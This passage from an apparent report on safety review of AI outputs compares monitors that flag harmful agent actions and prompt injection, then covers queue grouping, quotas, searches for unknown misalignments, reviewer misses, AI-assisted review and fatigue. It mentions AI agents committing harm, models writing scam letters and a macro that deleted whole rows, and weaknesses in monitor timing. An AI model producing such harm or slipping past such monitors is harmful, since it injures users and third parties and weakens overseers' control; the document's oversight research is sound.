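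| Whole conversation; the agent's latest action | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Quotes extracted from the conversation | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% |

The monitor with the highest AUROC had the worst timing. Nearly all the badly timed flags were early. They often fell on preparatory steps. The monitor that judged the tasks together tended to flag the user's message just before the agent committed to the harm. Accepting flags up to four messages early raised the share of well-timed flags by 14 to 27 points, depending on the monitor.

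Judging the agent's latest action worked much better on prompt injection, where 94.9% of first flags fell inside the window. The monitor that judged the tasks together was close to chance there, with an AUROC of 0.521.

How much an early flag matters depends on how the team uses flags. An automatic block at message 10 stops an agent that has done nothing wrong yet. A reviewer who opens the session at message 10 may see only harmless preparation and dismiss the flag, so the harm at message 60 goes unread. But if the team reads sessions after they end, an early flag leads reviewers to the same transcript as a well-timed one, so a score of 0 for early flags is too harsh.

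The percentages are probably too high because the researchers chose the thresholds on the test data. Choosing them on separate data lowered the share of well-timed flags by about 12 points on average. A single language model wrote the agents' messages and nearly all the tool results. Language models also marked where the windows open for the split-up goals, and in a check of 40 transcripts, two models chose exactly the same message only 67.5% of the time. A 10% false-positive rate would overwhelm the invented service's reviewers.

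Refusals caused further false alarms. Pramod and colleagues made versions of the transcripts in which the agent refused at the point where it would have begun the harm. With most of the language models they tried, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these, so reviewers would spend part of their time reading sessions in which the agent had behaved well.

A team can check its timing by recording, for each confirmed case, when the harm began, when the first flag came and when a person opened the case. A flag within minutes is little use if the case then waits for days, as METR found with Anthropic's internal review. For sessions still in progress, a dismissal should cover only the messages the reviewer read, so the session returns to the queue if later messages score above the cutoff. Suppose reviewers dismiss 1,000 unfinished sessions a week, a fifth of them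 return, and each takes 20 minutes to reread. The rereading adds 67 hours a week, as long as about 1,300 ordinary readings, or 13% of the weekly budget.

### Eighty copies of one fault

When one fault produces many similar violations, the ranker tends to give them similar scores, so they appear together in the queue. Suppose a reviewer has time for 100 outputs, and 80 of them are copies of the same scam letter. The team already knows about the fault that produced the letter and is working on a fix. The other 20 outputs include five violations, each caused by a different fault.

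Grouping near copies frees most of these places. The system compares the texts and shows the reviewer three of the 80, along with the size of the group. The next 77 outputs in the ranking then move up. Suppose those 77 include seven violations, each with a new cause.

| | Sorted by score | Copies grouped |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the known fault read | 80 | 3 |
| Other violations read | 5 | 12 |
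| Harmless outputs read | 15 | 85 |
| Precision | 85% | 15% |
| Different faults seen | 6 | 13 |

Precision falls from 85% to 15%, so a team that judged the queue by precision alone would reject the change. The number of different faults per 100 readings is the better measure here. The size of the largest group is also a useful warning sign, because a queue can become more precise just by filling up with examples of one fault.

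Grouping can hide violations if the groups are too broad. If the reviewer picks three of the 80 letters at random and all three are violations, the team can only be 95% confident that at least 31 of the 80 are violations. That is enough evidence to report the fault to developers, but not to suspend 80 accounts. To show with the same confidence that more than 90% of the group are violations, the reviewer would have to read 24 randomly chosen letters and find that all of them are violations.

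Repetition may also affect reviewers' judgment. *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* reports that moderators rated headlines they had seen before as more accurate than new ones, whether or not the headlines were true. A reviewer who has read 80 scam letters might start to see them as normal. The study tested belief in headlines rather than decisions about whether content violates a policy, so the effect may not carry over to safety review.

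Even without copies, one category can take up most of the queue. Suppose the 100 places go to 75 suspected frauds, 20 cases of harassment, four of dangerous medical advice and one of weapons instructions. A quota of at least 10 places per category would replace the 15 lowest-ranked suspected frauds with six more medical outputs and nine more about weapons.

If 4% of the displaced outputs and 2% of their replacements are violations, then over 10,000 readings under the quota, reviewers find about 60 fewer frauds and about 30 more medical and weapons violations, so ordinary recall falls. The quota may still be worthwhile under the team's severity weights, and it gives the team graded examples from categories where its ranker might be weak. But a quota can reserve places only for categories that somebody has already named.

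### Searching for faults nobody has named

OpenAI has tried to find unknown faults through users' reactions. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a system in which language models search past ChatGPT conversations for ones where the user's mood gets worse, then check whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might have caused it. The system uses only conversations from users whose settings allow it, and groups the results into themes.

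Conversations with worsening sentiment were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave. In one case, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete some data, and the model wrote one that deleted entire rows. The request was ambiguous, so the mistake became clear only when the user complained. A ranker that scored the macro alone would probably have missed it.

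Twice the usual violation rate is a weak signal for choosing what people read. At the hypothetical service's base rate, reviewers would find one violation in every 500 outputs they read, compared with one in 25 in the ordinary queue. OpenAI avoids this problem by having models read the outputs, so that people can start from the themes the models find. This takes a lot of computation, and the models' mistakes carry over into the themes.

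The method also depends on the person harmed being part of the conversation. A user who gets a convincing scam letter is satisfied, and the relative who loses her savings to it never talks to the model. OpenAI's search did find a user who wanted help asking someone for a gift card, which Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch", but only because the messages made the user seem distressed.

Some evidence suggests that the themes are real. They reproduced known differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, such as GPT-5's less colloquial tone. In a separate test, judges scored severity from 0 to 7, and more capable judges came closer to human experts' scores. But that test set had a higher share of problems than real traffic, and the reported evidence comes from OpenAI. Recovering known differences also doesn't show how many unknown faults the search misses. A review team could use a search like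 this to propose new categories for its quotas, alongside the random sample, which doesn't depend on anyone being upset.

### Violations that reviewers read and miss

The recall figures so far count every violation that a reviewer opens, whether or not the reviewer recognises it. If the invented service's queue contains 400 violations and reviewers recognise 280, the ranker's recall is 40% but the whole system's recall is 28%.

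Low precision makes such misses more likely. People miss a much larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reviews evidence of it among trained radiologists and airport security officers, and reports that most attempts to reduce it have had little success. Their task, searching images for a visible object, is similar to looking for one bad command in a long agent session, but less similar to grading a three-sentence reply.

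*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found the same effect among people labelling data. In one experiment, individual annotators missed more than half the positives when only 10% of the items were positive. Positives are even rarer in the invented service's queue, which has a precision of 4%.

Adding annotators did not reduce the misses in that experiment, because majority voting helps only when most individuals are right. If three annotators each miss 55% of violations independently, their majority misses 57%. If one flag were enough to send a case on, the three would miss only 17%. This would also produce more false alarms and require three readings per output, so 10,000 readings would cover only 3,333 outputs.

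The effect could be even stronger in the random sample from the unread remainder, where violations are far rarer than in the queue. If graders miss three of the six violations in a sample of 10,000, the team will estimate that the remainder contains 297 violations instead of 594, and the ranker's recall will appear to be 57% when it is actually 40%. The team can reduce this risk by mixing the sample into the ordinary queue, so that graders can't tell which outputs come from below the cutoff.

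A better ranker also helps here, because a queue with more violations keeps reviewers alert. Grouping and quotas have the opposite effect. When grouping cuts precision from 85% to 15%, reviewers see more kinds of violation but may also miss more violations.

### Showing reviewers what the machine found

One way to reduce misses is to show reviewers why the system selected an output. Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*, studied this in reviews of AI-generated video adverts, where a common defect is a product that doesn't match its photographs. Reviewers who could see the findings of AI judges marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes. Two reviewers who watched the same 60 adverts without the findings marked 26% on average. One of them had marked 57% of scenes when reviewing the adverts with the findings two weeks earlier, but marked 19% without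 them.

The judge's findings may have pointed reviewers to real defects or persuaded them to mark good scenes as defective. Reviewers accepted 75% of its findings about products. On other scenes, which people had labelled without seeing the judge's output, only 46% of its flags were correct. Those scenes probably had fewer defects, which would explain part of the gap. Nobody labelled the reviewed adverts independently, so we can't tell how many of the extra marks were correct.

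In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study with reliable labels to check against, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge whether sentences written by an AI system were accurate, with different kinds of help from a second AI system. The main results cover the 280 sentences on which the second system was least confident.

When the AI's verdict on a sentence was right, showing people its search results and quoted evidence, but not the verdict, raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, a difference that chance could explain. Adding the AI's verdict and reasoning raised accuracy to between 84% and 86% when the verdict was right, but made people less accurate than they were without help when the verdict was wrong.

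Once the pool of raters had become more practised, the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing the verdict, reasoning and confidence together now lowered accuracy overall. Full-time safety reviewers are probably more like the practised raters.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) found a similar pattern on 191 questions that a model was unsure about, some of them about detecting deception. Seeing the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points when the model's own answer was right. When it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant. People improved mostly by adopting correct suggestions rather than by catching mistakes.

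At 4% precision, 96% of the outputs in the queue are false alarms, so most of a safety reviewer's job is catching the ranker's mistakes. A reviewer who trusts the ranker will uphold flags on many harmless outputs, and one who has learned to distrust it may dismiss real violations. These studies support caution about showing reviewers a score alone, but none of them tested people on a queue with so few true cases, so we can't tell from them how large the effect would be in safety review.

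In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked labels that an AI system had assigned to emissions tables. Those with a more favourable view of AI left more of its errors uncorrected. Accuracy was 68% when the task required people to supply corrections, compared with 66% when it did not.

A reasonable procedure is to have reviewers grade the output first, then show them the passages that led to the flag and let them revise the grade. The system should keep both grades, because only the first can measure independent agreement. In the advert study, several people reviewed the same scene. Only one reviewer marked the problem in 26 of the 29 cases that the judge hadn't flagged, compared with 30 of the 260 that it had.

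Showing findings slows reviewers down, with the median advert review taking 4.1 minutes with them and 2.9 without. At the same proportional slowdown, the invented team could read about 7,100 outputs a week instead of 10,000. Suppose those 7,100 contain 340 of the queue's 400 violations, and the findings raise the share that reviewers recognise from 60% to 90%. Reviewers would then catch 306 violations instead of 240. If the share rose only to 65%, they would catch 221, and the team would do better without the findings.

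### Fatigue and workload

Reviewers may also become less careful as a session goes on. One advert reviewer worked both with and without the findings visible. Without them, the reviewer marked 25% of scenes in the first 20 adverts, 21% in the next 20 and 12% in the last 20, while median review time fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. With them, the figures were 61%, 50% and 59%. This evidence comes from one person and from an analysis that Agarwaal and colleagues describe as exploratory.

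Other evidence suggests fatigue isn't inevitable. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) found that online crowd workers stayed consistent throughout their time on a task. But crowd workers can stop or switch tasks when they get tired, which a safety reviewer with a daily quota often can't do.

Nobody seems to have measured how fatigue develops in people who review the actions of AI agents. Turan (2026) simulated it in *Oversight Has a Capacity* and found that sending reviewers more cases can let more dangerous actions through. The result follows from his assumption that reviewers get less reliable after a certain number of cases, and he says a study of real reviewers is still to be done.

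A team can check its own records for reviewer fatigue only if it shuffles the queue, though urgent cases can still go first. When reviewers read in order of score, they confirm fewer violations towards the end of a shift because the later outputs scored lower. If each shift's outputs come in random order, a fall in the rate of confirmed violations is more likely to be due to the reviewer.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a maximum load for each reviewer. When cases exceed it, the system has to slow down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. The invented team's 13 reviewers each read about 154 outputs a day. A limit of 120 would reduce the weekly total to 7,800. The team would then miss any violations in the other 2,200 outputs, though less tired reviewers might catch enough additional violations in the 7,800 to make up for them.

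The same framework recommends slipping known bad outputs into the queue to test whether reviewers catch them. Suppose the invented team replaces the 200 lowest-ranked outputs in the week's queue with violations from past incidents, spread across every shift. If reviewers miss 60, the miss rate is 30%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 24% to 37%. The test takes 10 hours of reading, and the team has to keep reviewers from taking action on the accounts involved in the past incidents.

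The planted violations also raise the share of violations in the queue from 4% to about 6%, which may make reviewers more alert. That would be a benefit, but the measured miss rate would then be lower than the actual rate in weeks without planted cases.
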